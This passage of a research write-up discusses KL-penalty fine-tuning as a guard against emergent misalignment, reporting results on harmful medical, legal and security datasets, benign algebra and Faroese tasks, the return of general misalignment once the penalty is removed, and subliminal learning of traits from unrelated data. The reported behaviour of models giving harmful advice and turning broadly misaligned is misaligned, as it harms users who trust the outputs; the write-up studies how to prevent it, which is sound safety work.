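| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty cut general misalignment by 91% or 92% on every dataset, although the general questions played no part in computing it. It also cut the narrow behaviour in the training data by between 31% and 62%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because they want customers to be able to teach a model unusual things. When the narrow behaviour is harmful medical advice, most people would call the reduction a benefit. The penalty applies to any change from the original model, whether harmful or useful.

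A harmless task showed this more clearly. The researchers wrote algebra problems in which arithmetic symbols swap meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The objective alone doesn't obviously explain this failure. With two possible answers and a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy would answer correctly about two thirds of the time, even if the original model did so only once in a million tries. How training approached that optimum, or how the penalty added up over tokens, may have mattered more.

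The KL penalty hurt other tasks much less. On questions in Faroese, a language that chat models rarely see, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller Qwen model rose from 66% to 88% with the penalty and to 91% without it. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences are weak evidence. Training on the mixed data worked better overall, preventing slightly more general misalignment without blocking the algebra task. But 11% to 15% of the resulting model's general answers were incoherent, compared with at most about 2% under the KL penalty.

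The protection a KL penalty gives may not last beyond the training run that uses it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn the bad behaviour in one domain only, but that general misalignment is a more stable solution and fits the data more efficiently. The researchers used a KL penalty to keep the behaviour narrow. Their post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned. A provider would therefore need to apply the penalty in every later round of fine-tuning on such data, and measure it against the original aligned model each time.

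This is also a problem for schedules that relax the penalty so that the model can learn its task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a penalty that starts strong and decays during training, to counter subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. That could work if the model picks up unwanted traits mainly at the start, but the reversal that Soligo and colleagues saw happened after the penalty had already worked.
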